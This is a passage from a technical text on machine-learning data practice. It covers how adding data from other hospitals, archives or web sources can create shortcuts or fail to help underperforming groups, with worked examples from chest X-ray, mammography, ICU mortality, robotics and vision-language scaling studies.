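Slice Tuner, a system by Ki Hyun Tae and Steven Whang (2021), takes this approach. It fits a learning curve to each group, calculates how many examples to buy from each, and refits the curves as new data arrives. Refitting matters because early curves can be badly wrong, as they were in the Goodreads pilots. A developer can also decide in advance to stop buying examples for a group after, say, two batches without a measurable gain.

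### What collection asks of the people in the data

When the examples are people, the price of a label doesn't include everything they give up. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, point out that being represented in a dataset usually means being surveilled. Someone who refuses a face scan will be missing from the face database. Some communities may refuse collection under any circumstances, and others may agree only for a particular use or to an organization they trust. A group's low share of the training data can therefore reflect its members' choice, and a developer who responds by searching harder for their data would override that choice.

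Some attributes used as group labels, such as gender identity and sexual orientation, can't be read from a picture or may change over time. Guessing them can produce wrong labels, and even correct labels can put people at risk. People with rare combinations of attributes are also easier to identify, so a leak would often harm the smallest groups most.

Casual Conversations, a collection of video clips with sound, is one example of gathering such data with people's participation. Its creators paid people to perform everyday actions, such as waving at the camera, and participants stated their own gender. The creators tried to balance the groups and reported how many examples each contained. The collection was first used to detect manipulated videos, but they released it more widely so that others could test models for unequal performance. Asking participants directly avoids both the search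 and the guesswork. But Bergman and colleagues note that the collection recorded gender as binary, so it can't be used to measure how well a model works for anyone outside those two categories. Many clips of the same person also add less variety than the same number of clips of different people.

The law can prevent developers from recording the labels they need. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act allows some use of such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. In the United States, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages.

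Other rules require group data. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, requires published audits to report results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, as Tomar describes. The audits must also state how many people have no recorded category. But the implementing rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, so a group as rare as the blond men in CelebA could be missing from the published results.

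## What happens when data from other sources is added

A developer who can't find more examples of a poorly performing group in their own data source may find them at another hospital, in another archive or in another region's survey. But combining sources can create a shortcut that none of them contained alone, as happened with the two photo archives.

### How pooling creates a shortcut

Compton and colleagues report pneumonia in 6.82% of the 243,000 chest X-rays in the MIMIC collection, compared with 1.31% of the 113,000 in the NIH collection. The table shows the results of combining the two collections.

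| | MIMIC | NIH | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with pneumonia | about 16,600 | about 1,500 | about 18,100 |
| Images without pneumonia | about 226,400 | about 111,500 | about 337,900 |
| Share with pneumonia | 6.82% | 1.31% | 5.07% |

MIMIC supplies 92% of the pneumonia images but only 67% of the images without pneumonia. Recognizing which hospital an image came from therefore helps to predict pneumonia in the combined data, but not within either hospital's data.

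Bayes' rule shows how this affects a prediction:

odds of pneumonia for this image = odds of pneumonia at the hospital × strength of the evidence

Suppose the visible findings are 20 times more common in patients with pneumonia than in patients without it. For a patient with these findings, the odds of pneumonia are 0.073 × 20 = 1.46 at MIMIC, a probability of 59%, and 0.013 × 20 = 0.26 at NIH, a probability of 21%. A model that gives the more likely answer would therefore diagnose pneumonia in the MIMIC patient but not in the NIH patient. This raises average accuracy on the combined data, so training with ERM favors it, but the model then misses pneumonia in the NIH patients with these findings who do have it.

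The shortcut requires a model to recognize the hospital, which is easy. When Compton and colleagues cropped each X-ray to its central 8 by 8 pixels, a network could still separate MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time. A simple classifier could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the representations of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals whose images those networks had never seen. It could identify the disease with only 70% to 80% accuracy.

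Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had reported a more extreme case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from NIH. They measured performance by AUC, the share of sick-healthy patient pairs in which the model scores the sick patient higher. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

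| Test images | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on NIH | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 0.862 | 0.773 | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.802 | 0.695 | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.733 |
| Indiana (a third hospital system) | 0.756 | 0.725 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both hospitals looked excellent on the combined test set. Within each hospital, though, it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone, so most of its apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart. It also had the highest AUC in Indiana, which suggests that pooling the data may have improved its ability to detect pneumonia as well. But the Indiana images included only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to be sure.

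Part of the difference in pneumonia rates came from labeling. Mount Sinai reports were labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other hospitals used.

The same problem can arise within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers. A network correctly identified which of the two every test image came from, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A developer should therefore treat a new scanner or department as a new source.

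### Adding a second hospital in 108 settings

Compton and colleagues tested how often pooling harms the worst group. They used four collections (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest) and nine labels, including seven diseases. For each of the 108 combinations of a label and an ordered pair of hospitals, they trained one network on data from the first hospital and another on data from both, three times each. The test images always came from both hospitals, and the four groups were patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

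Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings. This is surprising because half of the groups came from the added hospital, so the larger training set resembled the test set more closely than the original did. When the researchers cut the combined training set to the size of the original, the share of settings that got worse rose from 43% to 51%. Some of the benefit of adding a second hospital therefore came from having more images.

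The effect depended on the disease and the source of the added data. Adding NIH data, which has low rates of most of the diseases, lowered worst-group accuracy in 16 of 27 settings, compared with 9 of 27 for MIMIC. For most diseases, the rarer the disease was at the added hospital relative to the original one, the worse the result.

But a large difference in rates was not always harmful. An enlarged heart is nearly seven times as common in MIMIC as in NIH, yet adding hospitals almost always improved its detection, while pneumonia detection rarely improved. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on the hospital as a clue. This fits the earlier bird example, in which the network relied on the shortcut only when the core feature was the weaker clue.

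They then removed the correlation by subsampling, discarding healthy images from the hospital where the disease was rarer until the two hospitals' disease rates matched. This balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had lowered it, but beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. In the 61 settings where pooling had helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26.

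The published proportions imply that balanced pooling did worse than using a single hospital's data in 21 of the 108 settings, compared with 47 for plain pooling. Balanced pooling is the better default, but a developer still has to compare it with using no outside data.

Balancing the datasets by matching NIH's pneumonia rate to MIMIC's means keeping only about 21,700 of NIH's 113,000 images. Balancing did worse than plain pooling in 27% of settings, but this fell to 16% when the researchers held the size of the training set constant. Reweighting would have kept all the images, but they did not try it.

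Balancing can also fail when the hospital is hard to recognize. Suppose a grey patch on an X-ray can come either from disease or from one scanner's settings. A network can allow for this if it can identify which scanner took the image. Otherwise it will confuse the two, even if both hospitals have the same disease rate. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The hospital could be identified from the networks' representations 93% of the time for atelectasis, compared with 99% for the other diseases.

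### Could a shifted threshold explain the drop?

A classifier's accuracy on sick patients depends on its threshold, the probability above which it reports disease. Compton and colleagues' networks used a threshold of 50%. Few patients reach that threshold when the disease is rare, and the median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%. Adding data from a hospital where the disease is rarer lowers the predicted probabilities further, so worst-group accuracy can fall even if the network ranks patients by risk as well as before.

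A hypothetical model shows how large this effect could be. It reduces each X-ray to one score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for patients without pneumonia and 1.5 for patients with it. The model's AUC within each hospital stays at 0.86, and only the pneumonia rate it learned from its training data changes.

| Training data | Strength of evidence needed to report pneumonia | Cases found at MIMIC | Cases found at NIH |
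|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC only | 13.7 | 16% | 16% |
| Both, if the model ignores the hospital | 18.7 | 11% | 11% |
| Both, if the model recognizes the hospital | 13.7 at MIMIC, 75 at NIH | 16% | 2% |

Worst-group accuracy falls by 5 points if the model ignores the hospital, even though it uses no shortcut, and by 14 points if it recognizes the hospital. Choosing a new threshold for each hospital would fix both models, because neither ranks patients worse than before.

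To check for a shortcut, Compton and colleagues divided the test images by whether a guess based only on the hospital would be right. For pneumonia, that guess is right for sick patients at MIMIC and healthy ones at NIH, and wrong for the rest. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose on the images where the guess is right and fell on the others. A general fall in predicted probabilities doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it would raise accuracy on healthy patients at both hospitals.

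They also point out that in 44 of those 47 settings, the worst group was one that the shortcut gets wrong. This is weaker evidence, because the same was true in 48 of the 61 settings that improved.

The evidence therefore favors a shortcut over a general shift. But the researchers did not repeat the comparison with a new threshold for each hospital, so it is unclear how much of the loss new thresholds would have recovered. Choosing a threshold takes only a modest number of labeled patients from each hospital, but if the network has become worse at ranking patients, the developer needs different data or a different training method.

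### Evidence that doesn't depend on the threshold

Zech and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The experiment used AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients, so the choice of threshold can't affect it.

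| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals together | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the network did on patients from the two training hospitals and, broadly, the worse it did in Indiana, where the shortcut was useless. Neither the threshold nor the overall pneumonia rate can explain this. But the intervals for Indiana extend about 0.09 either way, because the test again included only 39 cases. The researchers tested whether each network did worse in Indiana than on its own hospitals, but not whether the unbalanced networks did worse in Indiana than the balanced one.

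In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) found a clearer loss. They started with 5,997 exams from a Canadian breast screening programme, of which only 149 were suspicious, and added abnormal cases from two public collections, CMMD and CBIS-DDSM, which contain no normal exams. The AUC on the same Canadian test images fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with CMMD, 0.640 with CBIS-DDSM and 0.620 with both.

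The paper attributes the loss to differences between the collections that remained even after all the images were processed the same way. A classifier could tell the three collections apart almost perfectly, and every outside image was abnormal, so a model could have labeled the outside images correctly just by recognizing which collection they came from.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They tested the models on sets that combined normal Canadian exams with abnormal cases from all the training sources. A model that recognized outside images should have scored nearly all of the outside cases above the normal exams, giving an AUC close to 1 unless the sets contained very few outside cases. The AUC was only about 0.65, so the models apparently did not use the shortcut, at least not fully.

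How the researchers built their training batches may have contributed to the loss. Each batch of 80 images contained exactly 20 abnormal ones, so outside cases replaced Canadian ones. The Canadian training set had only about 100 suspicious exams, while each outside collection has more than 1,600 cases, many of them showing obvious tumours. Screening has to catch subtle signs, so the models may have learned mostly from cases unlike those in the test.

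### Weighing size against similarity

Outside data can bias a model's predictions even when there is no shortcut, if similar cases have different outcomes in the two sources. *CTRL Your Shift* (2025) analyzes this problem for models that sort cases into categories and predict the average outcome in each. More data makes the averages less noisy, but the error from the difference between sources grows with the outside source's share of the data.

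The simplest case has one category. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the death rate of a group from n_home patients of its own and n_out patients from elsewhere, where the true rate differs by s. The expected squared error is σ²/n_home with its own patients alone, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. With all the patients, it is

σ² / (n_home + n_out) + (outside share of the data × s)²

Rearranging shows that pooling gives the better estimate when

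s² < σ² × (1/n_home + 1/n_out)

For a death rate near 10%, σ² is 0.09. With 100 patients from the home source and 1,000 from an outside source, pooling helps as long as their death rates differ by less than 3.1 percentage points. With 10,000 and 100,000 patients, the rates must differ by less than 0.3 points. The same outside source can help a group with few home examples and harm a group with many, so a developer should judge it separately for each group.

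In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) showed that adding data from a large outside source can hurt a model's performance on the original source. They trained models to predict income from 4,000 census records from South Dakota, then added 12,000 from California. Accuracy in South Dakota fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points for four of the five types of model, and accuracy for the worst-performing racial group fell by 2.3 to 3.5 points. The added records improved accuracy on a test set drawn from both states, so whether they were worth adding depends on where the developer will use the model.

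### Choosing hospitals by similarity

Shen and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which sources would help. They trained models to predict which patients would die, using records from 12 American hospitals with intensive-care units, each with more than 2,000 patient stays. The effect of adding one hospital's records varied widely. With logistic regression, adding hospital 443's records raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

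Their distance score measures how easily a classifier can tell two hospitals apart:

1. Combine records from the outside hospital and the home hospital, and label each with its source.
2. Train a classifier to predict the source from the patient's measurements and outcome.
3. Average the probability of "outside" that the classifier gives to the outside hospital's records.

A score near 0.5 means that the classifier can hardly tell the hospitals apart, and a score near 1 means that it nearly always can. Scores from 50 records correlated at 0.955 with scores from 2,000, so a hospital could share a small sample before anyone negotiates for the rest.

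When a model trained at one hospital was used at another, higher scores were associated with larger losses. The correlation was only −0.30, so the score accounts for about 9% of the variation in losses. Differences between the hospitals in age, sex, race and mortality did not significantly predict the losses.

The researchers used the score to choose three hospitals whose data they would add to hospital 199's. The AUC was 0.842 with hospital 199's data alone, 0.855 after adding the three closest hospitals and 0.826 after adding the three furthest. (The paper's text says "worst" for both of these additions, but the first clearly refers to the closest three.) Adding a random mixture of hospitals left the AUC at 0.842.

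These differences are small for test sets of 400 patients. At death rates of 5% to 10%, each test set has only 20 to 40 deaths, so a single AUC has a standard error of about 0.05. Averaging over repeated runs and comparing models on the same patients reduce the uncertainty, but the result is still modest evidence for the score.

### How few patients a worst-group result can rest on

The effect on the worst racial group was much larger and less consistent. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised worst-group accuracy at hospital 443 from 0.583 to 0.833. At hospital 199, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the drop.

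Patient counts reported in a later study of the same hospitals, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), support this suspicion. The table scales the counts down to a test set of 400.

| Group | Hospital 199, all patients | Expected among 400 | Hospital 443, all patients | Expected among 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,434 | 385 | 1,119 | 173 |
| Black | 42 | 7 | 1,352 | 210 |
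| Other | 48 | 8 | 83 | 13 |
| Asian | 3 | 0 or 1 | 12 | 2 |

At hospital 199, every group except white patients would have eight members or fewer in the test set. A fall from 0.750 to 0.500 could therefore mean only one or two fewer correct predictions, such as 3 out of 4 becoming 2, or 6 out of 8 becoming 4.

The gain at hospital 443 may be just as fragile. The figures 0.583 and 0.833 equal 7 out of 12 and 10 out of 12, and a test set of 400 would contain about 13 patients in the "Other" category. The match could be a coincidence, since the results were averaged over repeated runs. Either way, neither figure shows that adding similar hospitals helps or harms a racial group.

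### Rules that failed to predict which source would help

Tan and colleagues started with 1,000 training patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group. They then repeated the comparison with calibration, which adjusted each trained model's probabilities to match the outcomes of 200 held-out patients. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, from adding the best, median and worst source.

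| Group | Best | Median | Worst | Best, calibrated | Median, calibrated | Worst, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

For Black patients, the choice of source appears to make a difference of more than 8 points, but luck exaggerates this difference because the researchers identified the best and worst sources after seeing the results. Even if 11 outside hospitals were all equally useful, random variation with a standard deviation of 2.6 points would produce a gap this large between the highest and lowest results. Variation of that size is plausible because some test sets would have contained only six or seven Black patients.

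The researchers conclude that combining a good source with calibration gives the best results and improves the worst cases. But in their figures, the worst case improved only for white patients. For Black patients, calibration made both the best and worst cases worse.

They then tested three rules for choosing a source in advance:

- choose the source where the group makes up the largest share of patients
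- choose the source with the most patients from the group
- choose the source whose patients from the group are most similar to those at home, using Shen and colleagues' distance score

None of the three rules reliably predicted the change in accuracy. With logistic regression and a tree-based model, the rules had no significant relationship with the change for any group. With a neural network for time series, all three rules predicted the change for Black patients but not consistently for other groups.

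This is a warning against choosing a source by its demographics. Representation and similarity may still matter, because noisy measurements of the change in accuracy would hide a modest relationship. Shen and colleagues had also validated the score on overall AUC, which they could measure more precisely than accuracy for a small group.

### The mean-discrepancy criterion

Tan and colleagues propose a different rule, based on what they call *mean discrepancy*. This is the difference between how often a model predicts an outcome for a group and how often it occurs:

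discrepancy = |share predicted to die − share who died|

Suppose 10 of 100 patients die, and the model predicts death for 4, of whom 3 die. The discrepancy is 6 points. The model makes 8 errors, 7 missed deaths and 1 false alarm. False alarms and missed deaths cancel out in the discrepancy but both count as errors, so

discrepancy ≤ 1 − accuracy

The rule is to add the source that most reduces the group's discrepancy. In the experiments, additions that lowered a minority group's discrepancy also tended to raise accuracy on that group.

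This relationship is nearly true by definition. When deaths are rare and a model seldom predicts them, it raises few false alarms, so nearly all its errors are missed deaths and the discrepancy nearly equals the error rate. A low discrepancy doesn't guarantee a low error rate, however. If a model evaluated on 100 patients predicts death for 10 who survive and misses the 10 who die, its discrepancy is zero and its error rate is 20%.

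The rule also saves no work, because to compute the discrepancy a developer must train a model with each candidate source and test it on labeled patients from the home group, and could then measure accuracy directly. The discrepancy is more useful for diagnosis, since a large value suggests that a different threshold might fix much of the problem without new data.

### The same problem in robot training

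In robotics, data sources differ in camera angle and setting rather than disease rate. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. Each laboratory contributed a narrow range of scenes and tasks, with little overlap between laboratories. When three models trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulation of one laboratory's setup, all three tried to pick up a cola can, a task that appeared only in another laboratory's data.

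The researchers derived a formula for how strongly irrelevant features, such as camera angle, predict the task when two equally large sources have no angles or tasks in common:

strength of the link = 4 / (diversity + 4)

Diversity is the sum of four entropies, one for the angles and one for the tasks in each of the two sources. With k equally common options, the entropy is log₂ k. If each source has one angle and one task, the diversity is 0 and the link has its maximum strength of 1. If each has four angles and four tasks in every combination, the diversity is 8 and the strength falls to one third. Overlap between the sources weakens the link further.

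The researchers tested this on a real robot arm with two cameras. In the training data, one task appeared only from the first camera and another only from the second. When they swapped the cameras, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials and often performed the wrong task. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. Success on the swapped combinations rose to 75%, and the robot no longer chose its task by camera angle. The new data included neither of the swapped combinations, so the gain came from breaking the link between camera and task.

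More variety did not always help. In a simulation, the researchers increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle. Success on new combinations fell to zero.

These experiments were small, and results from robot tasks may not apply to diagnosis. But they suggest asking a second hospital for X-rays of both sick and healthy patients, taken on the same scanners and in proportions similar to the first hospital's. Such a set should be more useful than a larger one in which each hospital or scanner supplies X-rays of mostly sick or mostly healthy patients.

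### Deciding whether to accept a source

No score available in advance reliably predicts whether a source will help a particular group. A developer can rule out some sources with little effort but has to test the rest.

1. *Decide where the model has to work.* Set aside labeled validation and test cases from every home group. If the weak group has only eight test cases, finding more of them comes before any decision about sources.
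2. *Request a small sample and the label rates.* Compare how often each label occurs in each group, and ask how the source assigned its labels. Reject a source whose labels mean something different, unless someone can relabel the data. A source that supplies only one class needs special caution, because recognizing the source then reveals the label.
3. *Train a classifier to tell the sources apart.* Do this separately for each class, so that a difference in label rates doesn't affect the result. If the classifier succeeds and the label rates differ, expect a shortcut. With medical images it will almost always succeed, so the label rates matter more.
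4. *Train three kinds of model, several times each.* Use the home data alone, the home data plus the source, and the home data plus the source with label rates matched.
5. *Compare them within each hospital.* Choose a separate threshold for each hospital on the validation data, and measure both AUC and accuracy for the weak group. A score for all hospitals together can reward a model for recognizing the hospital.
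6. *Confirm the choice on the test cases.* Check the other groups as well, since a source that helps one can harm another.

| Result for the weak group at home | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| AUC and accuracy both rise by more than chance would explain | The source adds useful information | Accept |
| AUC stays the same, and accuracy falls only at the old threshold | The predicted probabilities have shifted | Set a new threshold, and accept only if another group gains |
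| AUC falls with plain pooling but not with matched label rates | The model recognizes the source | Accept only with matched rates, and only if this beats the home data alone |
| AUC falls with both kinds of pooling | The cases or their labels differ too much, or outside cases have crowded out home ones | Try a smaller share of outside data, then reject |
| The change is within the range of chance | The test is too small, or the source makes little difference | Don't pay for the source yet |

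## Whether pretraining on far more data removes the problem

Most developers now take a model that someone else has pretrained on a huge general dataset, such as captioned pictures from the web, and adapt it to their own task with a much smaller dataset. The strongest argument for more data is that the pretraining data already contains the core features and the rare cases, so the developer doesn't have to collect them.

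The argument for pretraining on far more data is partly that even rare cases become numerous. Waterbirds has only 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, but something that makes up 0.001% of a collection of 100 billion pictures appears a million times. Web pictures are also more varied than those in Waterbirds, where the link between birds and backgrounds is artificial, and include ducks on lawns and roads. A model that learned to recognize ducks from such pictures should be less likely to rely on the water.

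Last-layer retraining worked far better on Waterbirds with a pretrained network than without one, which gives some support for this. But web data also contains minority groups and spurious correlations, and a larger collection may contain more of both.

### Measuring robustness beyond average accuracy

A better model usually does better on unusual cases as well as ordinary ones. To find out whether pretraining helps with unusual cases beyond this general improvement, researchers use *effective robustness*, a measure that Taori and colleagues proposed. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) explains the measure with the ImageNet benchmark and ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose creators closely followed the original procedure. People do equally well on both, but most models trained on ImageNet score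 about 12 points lower on the newer one.

The first step is to test many ordinary models on both sets and fit a curve β that predicts the second accuracy from the first. For a new model f,

effective robustness = accuracy₂(f) − β(accuracy₁(f))

Suppose an ordinary model on the curve scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2. If a second model also scores 75% on ImageNet but scores 69% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 6 points, the difference between 69% and 63%.

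Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. More data in the same proportions therefore moves a model along the curve but not above it. The extra data can still help. If it raised the ordinary model from 75% to 80% on ImageNet and from 63% to 68% on ImageNetV2, the model's effective robustness would stay at zero, but it would make fewer errors on both test sets.

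A developer can draw the same plot for groups, with average accuracy on one axis and worst-group accuracy on the other. A pretrained model that lies above the curve has higher worst-group accuracy than its average accuracy would predict.

### What made CLIP robust

The second model in the example resembles CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class, so it needs no training examples for the task. It was among the first models with high effective robustness on several difficult test sets, including ImageNetV2 and a set of objects photographed from odd angles against random backgrounds.

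Fang and colleagues tested what had caused CLIP's robustness. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original text that Flickr users had attached to 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They then trained some models to match these pictures with their text and others to predict the usual class labels. Both kinds followed much the same curve, and neither was nearly as robust as CLIP.

They then did the reverse, using 15 million Flickr pictures from the YFCC collection, on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models. They started from a network that had learned from the pictures alone. For the next stage, they labeled 11% of the pictures by searching the captions for class names, and discarded the rest of the text. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP-style training on the full captions, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the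 class descriptions or the loss function also made little difference.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" concludes that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its training distribution, and that captions helped only by making it easy to assemble varied pictures. The experiments are evidence against the idea that size alone made CLIP robust, but they don't prove that variety did, because they compare whole collections that differ in many ways. If the paper's conclusion is right, training on 400 million pictures resembling ImageNet would have produced a more accurate model with ordinary robustness.

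### Mixing web sources

If the source matters, combining many sources might give a model the strengths of each. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested this by training CLIP models on six web sources, using at most 15 million pairs of pictures and captions in most experiments. No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock stock photos did best on sketches, while those trained on Reddit pictures were most robust to unusual angles and backgrounds.

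A mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, which was collected from across the web, gave a robustness curve between those of the two sources. Changing the proportions moved the curve smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same curve as the 15 million mixture, so mixing the sources still diluted the robustness of the better one.

Dilution lowers the accuracy expected on difficult test sets at a given level of ordinary accuracy. Doubling the data may still raise accuracy on those test sets, but by less than the gain in ordinary accuracy would suggest with the better source alone.

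The researchers also found a way to predict the effect of a new source with little compute. They trained one model on the existing data and another on the new data, then averaged the two models' outputs. The averaged model lay on almost the same curve as a single model trained on the combined data. A developer could use this method to reject a source before doing a full training run.

### How often a concept appears

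Most concepts are rare even in large pretraining datasets. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. They counted a pair only if the concept appeared in the caption and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset, even though different teams had collected and filtered the data in different ways.

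The researchers then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training pictures of the concept)

The pattern remained when they removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test pictures, and when they examined models trained only on artificial pictures and captions.

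Suppose that in this relation a is 0 and b is 10 points (both values are invented), and that a dataset of 400 million pairs has 1,000 pictures of a rare concept and a million of a common one.

| Training data | Accuracy, rare concept | Accuracy, common concept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current dataset | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Whole dataset 10 times as large | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Whole dataset 100 times as large | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
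| Current dataset and 99,000 more pictures of the rare concept | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

Growing the whole dataset improves performance on the rare concept but leaves the gap unchanged, because the gap depends only on the ratio of the two counts. Raising performance on the rare concept to 50% this way takes 39.6 billion new pairs, of which 99,000 show the concept. Collecting only those 99,000 pairs improves performance on it by the same amount and also narrows the gap.

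The straight line can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Once the common concept stops improving, further growth helps only the rare one, and the gap closes. The relation also comes from comparing different concepts within fixed datasets, so it doesn't show how accuracy on one concept changes as a dataset grows. Rare concepts may be harder for reasons other than rarity. Some of the rarest were species such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which are easy to confuse with their relatives.

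Udandarao and colleagues built a test set from the 290 rarest concepts and evaluated 40 CLIP models on it. The models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, though, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for the better ones.

### A hundred times as many pictures

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of dataset size directly in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion pairs of pictures and text from the web and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion, whose proportions differed from the whole only by chance. Every model saw 100 billion examples during training, so a model with 1 billion pairs saw each pair about 100 times. The comparison therefore separates the effect of new data from the effect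 of longer training.

Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on benchmarks of mainly Western pictures, but it significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity. The next table gives results for the largest of the three model sizes. Dollar Street contains photographs from homes around the world at different income levels, and GeoDE contains photographs of objects from different regions. Lower is better in every row.

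| Measure | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, naming objects in ImageNet | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Error, guessing where a Dollar Street photo was taken | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Error, naming household items in Dollar Street | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Disparity between income levels, Dollar Street | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Disparity between regions, GeoDE | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

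The largest gain was in guessing where a photo was taken, which shows that the model learned more about how places differ. But someone in a poor household needs the model to recognize objects such as a stove, and the last tenfold increase in data lowered the recognition error for these households by only 1.2 points.

The researchers conclude that more data reduces disparity in performance. Their figures support this for regions, where the disparity was already small. When the data increased a hundredfold, the disparity across income levels fell from 32.5 to 29.0 in the smallest model, rose from 29.7 to 30.4 in the middle one, and hardly changed in the largest. The largest model got better at recognizing household items without narrowing the gap between rich and poor homes, much as the logarithmic relation would predict.

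More data didn't remove a gender bias either. When the models had to label random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female", they chose "male" about 85% of the time at every scale.

The results for languages were more encouraging. The researchers tested how well the models matched pictures with captions in 36 languages. Seven that were rare in the data, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, gained more from the last tenfold increase than the common languages did, and the difference was greater in larger models.

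The researchers further improved results in the rare languages by raising each one's share of the training examples to 1%, which slightly lowered results in the common languages. For Maori, this was a thousandfold increase from 0.001%, so a model that sees 100 billion examples would see each of the roughly one million Maori pairs about 1,000 times. Even at this scale, the model's developers had to choose between repeating scarce examples and finding new ones.

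Many developers also filter web data for quality before training, which can undo some of the benefit of collecting it. Wang and colleagues used an existing CLIP model to select 5 billion image-text pairs that seemed well matched. Training on these pairs instead of an unfiltered English sample of the same size improved results on the Western benchmarks but worsened them on cultural diversity. The size of a collection before filtering is therefore weak evidence of how many rare cases a model has learned from.

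### Separating more text from larger models

Language models usually grow in two ways at once, with more parameters and more text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three collections of text to see how the gaps between kinds of text change with scale. They measured loss and followed the ratio

loss on one variety of English / loss on US English = γ × F^Δβ

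where F is the amount of computation used in training. If Δβ is negative, the ratio falls as F grows and the variety catches up. If it is positive, the variety falls further behind in relative terms.

Performance improved on every national variety they tested, but the gap to US English changed in different directions.

| Variety of English | Change in the relative gap for each tenfold increase in computation |
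|---|---|
| Canada | Narrows by 0.3 to 0.5 points |
| Singapore | Hardly changes |
| Nigeria | Widens by 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Sri Lanka | Widens by 0.5 to 0.9 points |

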